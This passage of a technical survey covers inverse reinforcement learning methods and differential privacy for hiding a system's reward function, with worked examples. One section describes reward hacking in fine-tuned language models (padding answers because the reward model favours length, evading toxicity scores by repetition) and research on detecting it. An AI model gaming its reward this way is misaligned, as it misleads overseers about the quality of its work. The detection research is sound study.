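A mistake in state 1 makes that state look almost as good as state 3, and a mistake in state 3 makes state 2 look best. A mistake in state 2 does the most damage because the agent's choices then require $V(2) \geq V(1) \geq V(3) \geq V(2)$. All the values must therefore be equal, and only constant rewards fit.

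A single mistake can have the same effect. Suppose an observer records thirty moves, ten from each state, and the agent goes right every time except once, in state 2. If the agent is exactly optimal, the two actions it took in state 2 must be equally good, so $V(1) = V(3)$. Together with the other two conditions, this again leaves only constant rewards.

### Why good agents can look random

An optimal policy is almost always deterministic, because exact ties between actions are rare, but real behaviour varies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists account for this variation by assuming the agent sees something the observer does not. Before each choice, every action $a$ gets a random bonus or penalty $z(a)$, called a shock, and the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + z(a)$. The agent makes no mistakes,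 but its choices look random to anyone who cannot see $z$. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale $\tau$, the observed probabilities are those of the entropy-regularised policy with temperature $\tau$. The average shock for a chosen action is $-\tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which corresponds to the entropy bonus. With a temperature of 1, the agent in the example goes left in state 2 only when the shocks favour left strongly enough. This happens about 15% of the time, and the average shock for left on those occasions is 1.9.

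The same probabilities can come from an agent that makes mistakes or from one that acts on private information. An observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone, although the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the agent's "errors". This equivalence also depends on the shocks being independent from one step to the next, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption made for ease of computation.

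### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability and does not rule any out because of a single action. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method in 2007. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over rewards, $P(R)$, and assumes that better actions are more probable. For observed pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i, a_i; R))}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i, b; R))}$$

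where $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-function for $R$ and $\alpha$ is the analyst's confidence in the agent. If $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches perfect play.

If $\alpha = 1$ and all rewards have the same prior probability, then after the thirty moves with one slip, the true reward is about 31,000 times as probable as a reward of zero everywhere, even though the exact condition excluded the true reward and kept the zero reward. But (0, 0, 2) is about 30 times as probable as the true reward, because $\alpha = 1$ implies more mistakes than this agent makes and a larger reward makes mistakes rarer. The reward (5, 5, 6) has the same likelihood as (0, 0, 1), so only the prior can distinguish them, no matter how many moves the observer records.

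Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst knows nothing about the reward beforehand, and a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, when most states probably have little reward. They state that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert is optimal and the analyst knows its whole policy. The penalty weight $\lambda$ then represents the strength of the prior belief in small rewards. The margin terms match less closely, because the program's score grows in proportion to the margin, whereas the log-probability of an action in the formula above levels off at zero.

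The posterior is too complicated to average exactly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. Pick a random reward on a grid of possible rewards and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Use the Q-value test to check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the proposed reward with a probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to the current one's, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.
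5. Return to step 2, and average the rewards visited.

The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward also has the smallest expected loss. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the prior is uniform and the bound on rewards shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states, the sampler converges in a number of steps that grows as $N^2$. They argue that the bound does not really restrict the method, because the analyst can rescale the recovered rewards. But with $\alpha$ fixed, shrinking the rewards also weakens the evidence that the observed behaviour provides. Their inequalities imply that the probabilities of any two reward functions then differ by at most a constant factor, so the theorem does not cover data that strongly favour one reward function.

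"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One agent had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. The policy result is more informative because the reward comparison used a plain L2 distance.

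### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Sampling a whole distribution over rewards is slow in large environments. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a single reward, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular form of IRL. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. Many policies collect the same features as the demonstrator on average, and the method picks the most random one:

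$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $D$ stands for the demonstrations. The method maximises causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices. Ordinary entropy over whole trajectories also includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

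Each feature constraint has a multiplier, and these multipliers turn out to be the reward weights $\theta$. For given weights, the solution is the entropy-regularised policy with temperature 1. Fitting $\theta$ is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Since $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$, the values cancel along a trajectory except at the start, leaving

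$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big] + \text{constant}$$

where the likelihood gives the action at time $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$. The derivative of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the model's own policy would collect, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

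If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model's policy $\pi_\theta$ does, that feature's weight increases. The algorithm alternates between solving for $\pi_\theta$ and taking a step along this gradient until the policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's.

Suppose the analyst of the three-state example knows that only state 3 has a reward but not its size, $\theta$, and the demonstrator is the earlier random agent, starting in state 1. The agent's discounted visits to state 3 total 5.64. With $\theta = 0$ the model moves at random and its visits total 2.54, so the gradient is 3.10 and $\theta$ goes up. With $\theta = 2$ the model's total is 7.01, so the gradient is −1.37 and $\theta$ goes down. The two totals match at the true value, $\theta = 1$.

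Bayesian IRL uses ordinary optimal Q-values, so the agent may choose a suboptimal action now but values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. Maximum causal entropy IRL instead uses an entropy-regularised model, in which the agent's values account for its future randomness.

Each gradient step requires solving a planning problem, and exact solvers can take time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Rawat and Rust describe a shortcut from economics, which Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. The analyst estimates the action probabilities from the data, then solves one linear system per feature and one more for the shocks, and never has to solve the planning problem again. Using other approximations, Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality.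 Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

Neither probability model works for an agent that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the agent in the example always goes left in state 2 and right elsewhere, and the observer sees the same number of moves from each state. The advantages of the three chosen actions are 0.9 times $V(2)-V(1)$, $V(1)-V(3)$ and $V(3)-V(2)$, which always add to zero. The likelihood is highest when all three are zero, so the best fit is a constant reward, as it was under the exact condition.

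### Several demonstrators, each with a declared bound

Habitual mistakes do less harm when several demonstrators make different ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues bound the duality gap of each demonstrator $k$ by $b_k$, which limits how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward consistent with all the bounds and do not model the noise.

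The bounds mean nothing until the reward has a fixed scale, so the rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs of state and action. Let $d_k$ be demonstrator $k$'s occupancy measure. Its shortfall under reward $r$ is the highest possible $r^\top d$ minus $r^\top d_k$. As in the exact case, a vector $v$ stands in for the highest return, so the feasible set contains every $r$ for which some $v$ satisfies

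$$M^\top v \geq r \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v - r^\top d_k \leq b_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The constraints stay linear, and one $v$ serves all the demonstrators because the highest return depends only on the reward.

If the agent in the example starts equally often in each state, the true reward becomes 0.5 for each action in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Demonstrator A goes left only in state 2, the mistake that left only constant rewards in the set, and has a shortfall of 0.285. With that shortfall as A's bound, the set again includes the true reward, but it also includes a reward of 0.5 for each action in state 1, under which A has the same shortfall. Demonstrator B, also suboptimal, goes left only in state 1. Its shortfall is 0.135 under the true reward and 0.285 under the alternative, so adding B with a bound of 0.135 removes the alternative and keeps the true reward.

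Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient test. Let $n$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $m$ the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below $m/n$, because a reward spread evenly over the visited pairs makes every earlier demonstrator optimal but leaves the new one short by $m/n$. For B, $m$ is 0.367 and $n$ is 3, so the threshold is 0.122. B's bound of 0.135 fails this test even though B does shrink the set, so failing the test doesn't show that a demonstrator leaves the set unchanged.

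### When the set is close to the right one

The target is the set of rewards under which the true optimal policy, with occupancy measure $d^*$, is optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the largest shortfall of $d^*$ under any reward in the recovered set. They prove two upper bounds on this error. Both assume that the declared bounds are never too small.

One requires demonstrators that are close to optimal, at least on average. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, with occupancy measure $d$ and average bound $b$, the error is at most

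$$\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + b$$

The average demonstrator falls short by at most $b$. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing $d$ with $d^*$ changes the return by at most the distance between them. For A and B, the best value of this bound is about 0.80, which rules out very little because no shortfall can exceed 1.

The other guarantee requires variety instead of near-optimal behaviour. Take any reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than $\eta$. There must be a correct reward $r'$ and a demonstrator $k$ such that $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ is within $\eta$ of its bound, and switching from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ favours the optimal policy over $k$. The error is then at most $\eta$, because $k$'s shortfall under $\tilde r$ splits into three parts:

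$$\underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d^* \text{ under } \tilde r}_{>\,\eta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')^\top(d^* - d_k)}_{>\,0} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d_k \text{ under } r'}_{\geq\, b_k - \eta}$$

The total exceeds $b_k$, so demonstrator $k$ rules out $\tilde r$. A finite number of demonstrators is enough if the condition also covers a shortfall of exactly $\eta$. However, the analyst cannot check the condition in advance, because it refers to the unknown optimal policy. It also needs accurate bounds, since a loose bound excludes few rewards and one that is too tight excludes the true reward.

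### Where likelihood and ranking methods fail

Kim and colleagues prove that two standard methods can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data that the method they propose handles well. For maximum entropy, the proof uses a single state with two actions. One demonstrator has a small bound and nearly always picks the better action, while many others have a bound of 1 and always pick the worse one. A bound of 1 rules out no reward function, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator. The maximum entropy likelihood pools everyone's choices, so with enough bad demonstrators every best fit ranks the worse action higher. The result covers a version that fixes each demonstrator's noise level beforehand, so it does not show that methods that estimate the noise from the data must also fail.

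Ranking methods learn a reward from judgements that one demonstration is better than another. The counterexample has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator is perfect, two mostly take the second-best action, and one always takes the worst. The ranking method learns only that each of the first three is better than the last, and it assigns the whole reward to the second-best action. The feasible-set method has more information, because it is given the perfect demonstrator's bound of 0. Adding the judgement that the perfect demonstrator is better than the two mediocre ones would also correct the ranking method's answer.

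### Grid-world and language-model experiments

The feasible set still contains constant rewards, so Kim and colleagues need a way to choose among its members in their experiments. They pick the reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. The agent heads for one corner of a 20 × 20 grid and can use 20 portals. Each demonstrator knows about some portals and ignores the rest. In one test, demonstrator $k$ knows $k$ portals, and in the other, each demonstrator knows a different portal and no others. Every demonstrator supplies 100 trajectories of 40 steps and has a declared bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

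| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows support the guarantee based on variety, since no demonstrator in those rows knew more than one portal. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score shows only that the reward is compatible with the optimal policy, not that it is informative.

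In the language-model test, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, as a reward function that scores answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of one to five tool calls, chosen from five tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The win rate is how often the model scored a correct answer above a copy with one tool name redrawn at random. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, worse than guessing. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the feasible-set method also had a baseline answer made entirely of placeholders.

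### Recovering rewards from fine-tuned language models

When a language model is fine-tuned on human feedback, a separate reward model scores its responses. The language model may then learn reward hacking, such as padding its answers because the reward model favours length. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this in the reward they reconstruct.

They treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal result is then an entropy-regularised policy measured relative to $\pi_0$, and its reward is

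$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the fine-tuned model and $c(x)$ is an unknown constant for each prompt. To estimate $R$, Beigi and colleagues give a neural network one response from the fine-tuned model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the fine-tuned one. The probabilities under $\pi_0$ and the constant $c(x)$ cancel in this comparison, so the method needs only samples from the two models. It also means that the data can never reveal $c(x)$. A comparison between two answers to one prompt is unaffected, but the reward cannot show whether a good answer to one question earned more than a good answer to another.

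The researchers tested the method with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the original language model and three random seeds per experiment. The Spearman correlation between the true and recovered rewards, which compares rankings, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.86. The abstract gives only the 0.89 figure. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84–88% of cases, and the top tenths of responses ranked by each overlapped by 89–93%.

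Training the original model on the recovered reward produced a close copy of the fine-tuned one. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the copy's answers 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The copy's average score under the true reward was 4.41, against 4.55 for the fine-tuned model and 2.15 for the original, so it recovered about 94% of the improvement. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a copy without reconstructing a separate reward, scored slightly higher, at 4.52, so a close copy is again only weak evidence about the reward.

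Beigi and colleagues looked for hacking by splitting the recovered reward into interpretable features and flagging those that contributed unusually strongly to known hacked responses. The flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple rules, such as checking the length, scored 0.58 to 0.79. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful against unknown kinds. It also needs about 50,000 prompts with responses from both models, which an outsider can collect only if the original model is available.

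A single reconstructed reward doesn't show how uncertain it is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore apply Bayesian IRL to the same kind of paired responses, updating the distribution over rewards after each of five rounds of data. They restrict the reward to a weighted sum of fixed text features. When they used the first-round reward to train a model to be less toxic, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Training with the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward, without these failures.

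The distribution narrowed with each round of updating, but this did not necessarily improve accuracy. When Bou and colleagues compared five rounds with a single round, five gave a far narrower distribution but similar accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the goal. For helpfulness, the recovered reward picked the fine-tuned model's response in about 73% of pairs, and increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised this by less than half a percentage point.

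## What does private training protect, and why can the reward still leak?

Private training deliberately adds noise while an algorithm computes a policy, so that the policy depends less on the secret data. Most private training methods are designed to provide differential privacy (DP), which guarantees that a randomised algorithm's output has nearly the same distribution on any two adjacent inputs. How much DP hides the reward depends mainly on which inputs count as adjacent.

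### Differential privacy in numbers

A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in S] + \delta$$

ε is the privacy budget. If we ignore δ, any output is at most 1.11 times as probable on one of two adjacent inputs as on the other at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as probable at ε = 1. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the output multiplies an attacker's odds between the two inputs by at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever else the attacker knows. An attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1 and 73% sure at ε = 1.

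The number δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that publishes the whole secret with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the definition, so δ has to be tiny, and a common choice is $10^{-5}$. With δ = 0 the guarantee is called pure DP.

Suppose the owner of the three-state system wants to hide which end of the row has the reward. The secret is either (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 0), and the best policies are "always right" and "always left" respectively. If the owner releases the best policy with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, each policy is three times as probable under one reward as under the other. This is pure DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and an observer who starts at even odds ends up 75% sure which end has the reward.

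A planner that uses no randomness does not protect the reward. An exact planner returns "always right" for the reward (0.5, 0, 0.6), but for (0.5, 0, 0.5) it makes an agent in state 1 stay there. An attacker who has narrowed the reward down to these two can run the planner on both and see which result matches the released policy. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes the same attack on any deterministic training algorithm.

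Two inputs are adjacent if they differ by no more than the unit the guarantee protects, which the designer chooses. In a database, the unit is usually one person's record. For rewards, Prakash and colleagues call two functions adjacent if the L2 norm of their difference is at most 1, while Wang and Hegde require that no single entry differ by more than 1. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are adjacent under Wang and Hegde's definition. They are not adjacent under Prakash and colleagues' definition because their L2 distance is 1.41, so getting from one to the other takes two adjacent steps.

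The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is the largest change in a result between adjacent inputs. The average of 10,000 ratings between 0 and 1 moves by at most 0.0001 when one person changes a rating, so a little noise hides the change. Values in an MDP are much more sensitive. Raising the reward in state 3 from 1 to 2 moves the values of the three states from (8.1, 9, 10) to (16.2, 18, 20), an L2 distance of 15.7. For a result with L2 sensitivity Δ and ε below 1, Gaussian noise gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if its standard deviation is at least

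$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε close to 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the three values need noise with a standard deviation of about 76, although none of them is above 10.

An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by computing something from a private output. This property is called post-processing. If $f$ is the attacker's computation and $T$ is the set of outputs that $f$ maps into $S$, then $f(\mathcal{M}(x))$ is in $S$ exactly when $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is in $T$, and the definition already covers $T$. IRL is such a computation because it uses only the released policy and public facts about the environment.

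Gohari and colleagues use post-processing to protect transition probabilities. They replace each row of probabilities with a random draw centred on it, from a distribution that keeps the entries non-negative and summing to 1, and then plan as usual. The privacy guarantee extends to the policy, but it covers only the transition probabilities, so the reward has no protection. Benvenuti and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward.

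Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. Releasing two policies trained on the same reward with fresh noise, each at ε = 1, uses a total privacy budget of ε = 2.

The guarantee also weakens as two rewards get further apart. If they are $d$ adjacency steps apart, applying the definition once per step raises the bound from $e^\varepsilon$ to $e^{d\varepsilon}$, a result called group privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $d = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, so an attacker who starts at even odds may become 99.995% sure. The failure term also grows, from $10^{-5}$ to about 0.13.

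The number of steps between two rewards depends on the units used. By Wang and Hegde's definition, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are one step apart. If the owner counts in pence instead of pounds, they become (0, 0, 100) and (100, 0, 0), which are 100 steps apart, although the best policies don't change.

### What counts as one step

A software vendor may claim that DP makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines in 2025 to help organisations assess such claims more consistently. The unit of privacy is especially easy to overlook in reinforcement learning, because researchers use at least three.

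One unit of privacy, used in ordinary deep learning, is a single training example, so adjacent datasets differ in one example. In reinforcement learning, an example might be one recorded step: a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

The unit of protection can also be everything one user contributes. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, consider a system that serves one user per episode, such as a program that recommends treatments to patients. They represent a user as a tree of the states and rewards that person would report in response to every possible series of actions. Adjacent inputs differ in one user's tree.

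Ordinary DP does not work well here because the treatment recommended to a patient should depend on that patient's data. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) explains that ordinary DP is incompatible with sublinear regret, so the average reward lost per user cannot shrink to zero as the system gains experience. Researchers therefore use joint differential privacy, which covers everything the system outputs except the actions it recommends to the user whose data is being protected.

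Joint DP holds even if all the other users pool what they have seen. Suppose a system publishes a running count of users with an illness and hides it by adding the same noise value every time. The published count is 2.3 after user 4 and 4.3 after user 6. Users 4 and 6 can subtract these counts, get 2, and work out that user 5 has the illness as well as user 6. An earlier definition, which covered only what later users see, would allow this leak, but Vietri and colleagues' definition rules it out.

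*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) proposes a related guarantee, trajectory-level DP, for systems that train on one group of users and then release the policy to others. This guarantee covers the released policy, so it also limits attacks that inspect the policy's exact probabilities. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) adds each user's reward function to the protected record.

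Prakash and colleagues, like Wang and Hegde, define the remaining unit as a change of size 1 in the reward function. It is the only one of the three that directly concerns a secret reward shared by the whole system.

| Unit | Adjacent inputs | What the guarantee hides |
|---|---|---|
| One training example | Datasets that differ in one recorded step | That step's effect on the policy |
| One user's trajectory | Groups of users that differ in one person | That person's states and rewards |
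| Reward change of size 1 | Reward functions at most 1 apart | Which of the two functions the owner used |

### How the noise enters

The most common method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It changes how a neural network learns from each batch of examples:

1. Compute the gradient for each example separately. This is the change in the network's parameters that would reduce its error on that example fastest.
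2. Shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit $C$. With $C$ = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$.
4. Take a step in the resulting direction and add its privacy cost to a running total.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$, so the noise hides the change. Rio and colleagues adapt this method to policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters directly to increase its expected return. They use each user's data for one update and then discard it, so that user's privacy loss doesn't accumulate over training. Limiting the gradient also stops the policy from changing too much at once, which standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) already try to prevent.

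For small environments, Vietri and colleagues add the noise to counters. At each time step, separate counters track how often each action was taken in each state, how much reward it earned and where it led. The policy depends on the data only through the noisy counters. With three states, two actions and ten steps per episode, there are 300 counters, but one user's episode adds to at most 30 of them. The noise therefore has to grow with episode length, not with the total number of counters.

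In the noisy Bellman update, Prakash and colleagues add Gaussian noise each time value iteration updates a state's value, and they assume that the attacker may see every update. Their calculation of the noise is flawed because the proof divides an inequality by a negative number without reversing its direction. They argue that the values for two adjacent rewards differ by at most $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of states. This bound is 1.5 for the three-state example, but the largest difference is actually at least 15.7.

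A similar figure is correct for a single update. If the previous values are already public, changing the reward changes the new values by exactly the difference between the two rewards, so the sensitivity is 1. But training takes many updates, and the noise must cover them all. With Gaussian noise, $T$ rounds of updates lose as much privacy as one release with $\sqrt{T}$ times the sensitivity. In the three-state example, shrinking the initial error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds. Keeping the total ε close to 1 would require noise of about 32 in every round.

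Wang and Hegde add noise to the entire Q-function. In their setting, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and a neural network estimates the Q-values. During training, the algorithm draws a random curve for each action, adds it to the estimated Q-values, and uses the sum to choose actions and to learn. Nearby states get similar noise, and querying the same state twice gives the same answer. If each query had fresh noise, an attacker could repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, leaving only a tenth of the noise. The privacy guarantee covers any change of up to 1 in the reward, even if the change affects every state. The required noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so training four times as long doubles it.

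### Privacy for records leaves the shared reward exposed

Suppose 10,000 people each rate the three states between 0 and 1, and a system uses the average ratings as its reward. One person can change each of the three averages by up to 0.0001. Adding noise with a typical size of 0.0003 to each average gives everyone pure DP with ε = 1. The noisy averages are still almost exact, so the system can find an excellent policy, and IRL can recover as much about the average reward as it could without the noise.

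This is the intended result. Balle and colleagues distinguish reconstructing one person's record from property inference, which reveals overall statistics of the data and generally does not compromise individuals. If the owner's secret is the average, a user-level guarantee does not protect it.

More users make the average easier to recover. In Vietri and colleagues' analysis, the number of episodes needed to learn a policy within α of the best has one term that grows as $1/\alpha^2$ even without privacy, and privacy adds another that grows as $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$. Cutting α tenfold multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10, so privacy accounts for a smaller share of the total. The bounds in He's analysis have a similar pattern. Over $K$ episodes, the main term in the regret grows as $K^{3/4}$ with or without privacy, and the privacy terms grow as $K^{5/8}$ and $K^{1/2}$. At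 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000.

Even local DP, in which users add noise to their data before sending it, does not hide an average. For the average rating of one state, with 10,000 users and ε = 1, the typical error is about 0.014 with local noise and 0.00014 with noise added centrally, and an attacker can use either estimate. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) shows that local DP also increases regret more than joint DP does, because it multiplies the regret, while joint DP only adds a smaller term.

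DP-SGD has a further problem when the secret is the whole reward function. Wang and Hegde point out that DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a change in one reward signal, but changing the reward function can change every signal in a batch. With a batch of 50, the size Prakash and colleagues used, the sum of the gradients can change 50 times as much as the noise is designed to hide. DP-SGD also relies on the chance that a random batch will omit the protected example, but a change to the whole reward function affects every batch.

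Prakash and colleagues give the example of a recommender trained separately for each user, with that user's ratings as the reward. If it trains on 500 ratings and protects each one at ε = 1, the bound for all 500 together is $e^{500}$, which is no protection. So this argument holds for record-level and user-level guarantees, but it does not apply to Wang and Hegde's method, whose guarantee covers the whole reward function.

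### A useful policy has to reveal something

Consider two rewards, $r_0$ and $r_1$, that no single policy serves well. Let $G_0$ be the set of policies that are good under $r_0$ and $G_1$ the set that are good under $r_1$. The sets do not overlap. Suppose private training is useful, in the sense that it produces a good policy with probability at least 0.9 under either reward. When the reward is $r_1$, the policy lands in $G_1$ at least 90% of the time, so it lands in $G_0$ at most 10% of the time. If the two rewards are $d$ steps apart, group privacy under pure DP gives

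$$0.9 \leq \Pr[\mathcal{M}(r_0) \in G_0] \leq e^{d\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(r_1) \in G_0] \leq 0.1\,e^{d\varepsilon}$$

and therefore $d\varepsilon \geq \ln 9$, which is about 2.2. For a success probability of 0.99 the minimum is 4.6. Allowing a δ of $10^{-5}$ makes almost no difference when the rewards are adjacent.

The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) meet the condition. Suppose the agent starts in state 2. Its discounted visits total 10, and the first is to state 2, so states 1 and 3 together get at most 9. Its return is the discounted number of visits to state 3 under the first reward and to state 1 under the second. The best possible return is 9 under either reward, but no policy, even a randomized one, can earn more than half of that under both. If a "good" policy is one that earns more than half the best return, a planner that succeeds 90% of the time needs ε of at least 2.2 under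 Wang and Hegde's definition of adjacency, and at least 1.1 under Prakash and colleagues' definition. When the two rewards are adjacent, a planner with ε = 0.1 can guarantee a good policy at most 52.5% of the time.

An observer can identify the reward at least 90% of the time without IRL, by checking whether the released policy lies in $G_0$ or $G_1$. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The best guess between two equally likely secrets is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two secrets give to any set of outputs. In the example, TV is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the formula also gives at least 90%.

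*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar comparison for learning from records, with two rewards whose data differ only in one rare context. If 1,000 records were spread evenly over 100 contexts, at most ten would differ on average. A private learner's output cannot change much in response to so few records, so it must sometimes do badly under at least one of the rewards.

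The argument applies only to rewards that need different policies. "Always right" is optimal for both (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1), so a useful planner can completely hide the difference between them. *Indistinguishable Agents* makes the same distinction for programs that shop or send messages on a user's behalf. A shopping program has to reveal a shoe size to buy shoes, but not the user's health. The paper proves that any program that completes the task must leak the information the task requires, and it trains a program to avoid leaking anything else. It measures leakage by an observer's advantage at telling two users apart, where 0 is guessing and 100 is certainty. In tasks that required talking to a shop's assistant, training cut the advantage from 80.9 to 3.1 while task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%.

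A good patrol route may have to reveal which area has the highest reward, but it may not have to reveal which has the second-highest.

### Choosing the best action discards noise

Suppose the owner solves the three-state example exactly, adds Gaussian noise to the final values and releases the policy that picks the action leading to the highest noisy value. The policy stays "always right" as long as the noisy values keep the order $V(1) < V(2) < V(3)$. Before noise, the gaps between neighbouring values are 0.9 and 1. If the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise on each gap has a standard deviation of about 0.28. This noise reverses the first gap about 7 times in 10,000 and the second about twice in 10,000, so the policy changes in about one draw in a thousand.

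In the other 999 draws, Ng and Russell's linear program returns exactly the same reward as it would without noise. Prakash and colleagues list a noise level of 0.21 for value iteration at ε = 10, so this amount of noise is not unusually small.

Picking the best action doesn't defeat DP, because post-processing preserves the DP guarantee. The noise in this example is far too small to give a meaningful guarantee over whole rewards, as the table shows for changes of L2 size 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$.

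| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the policy is still "always right" | Privacy budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | about 3,400 |
| 1 | 52% | about 190 |
| 5 | 23% | about 18 |
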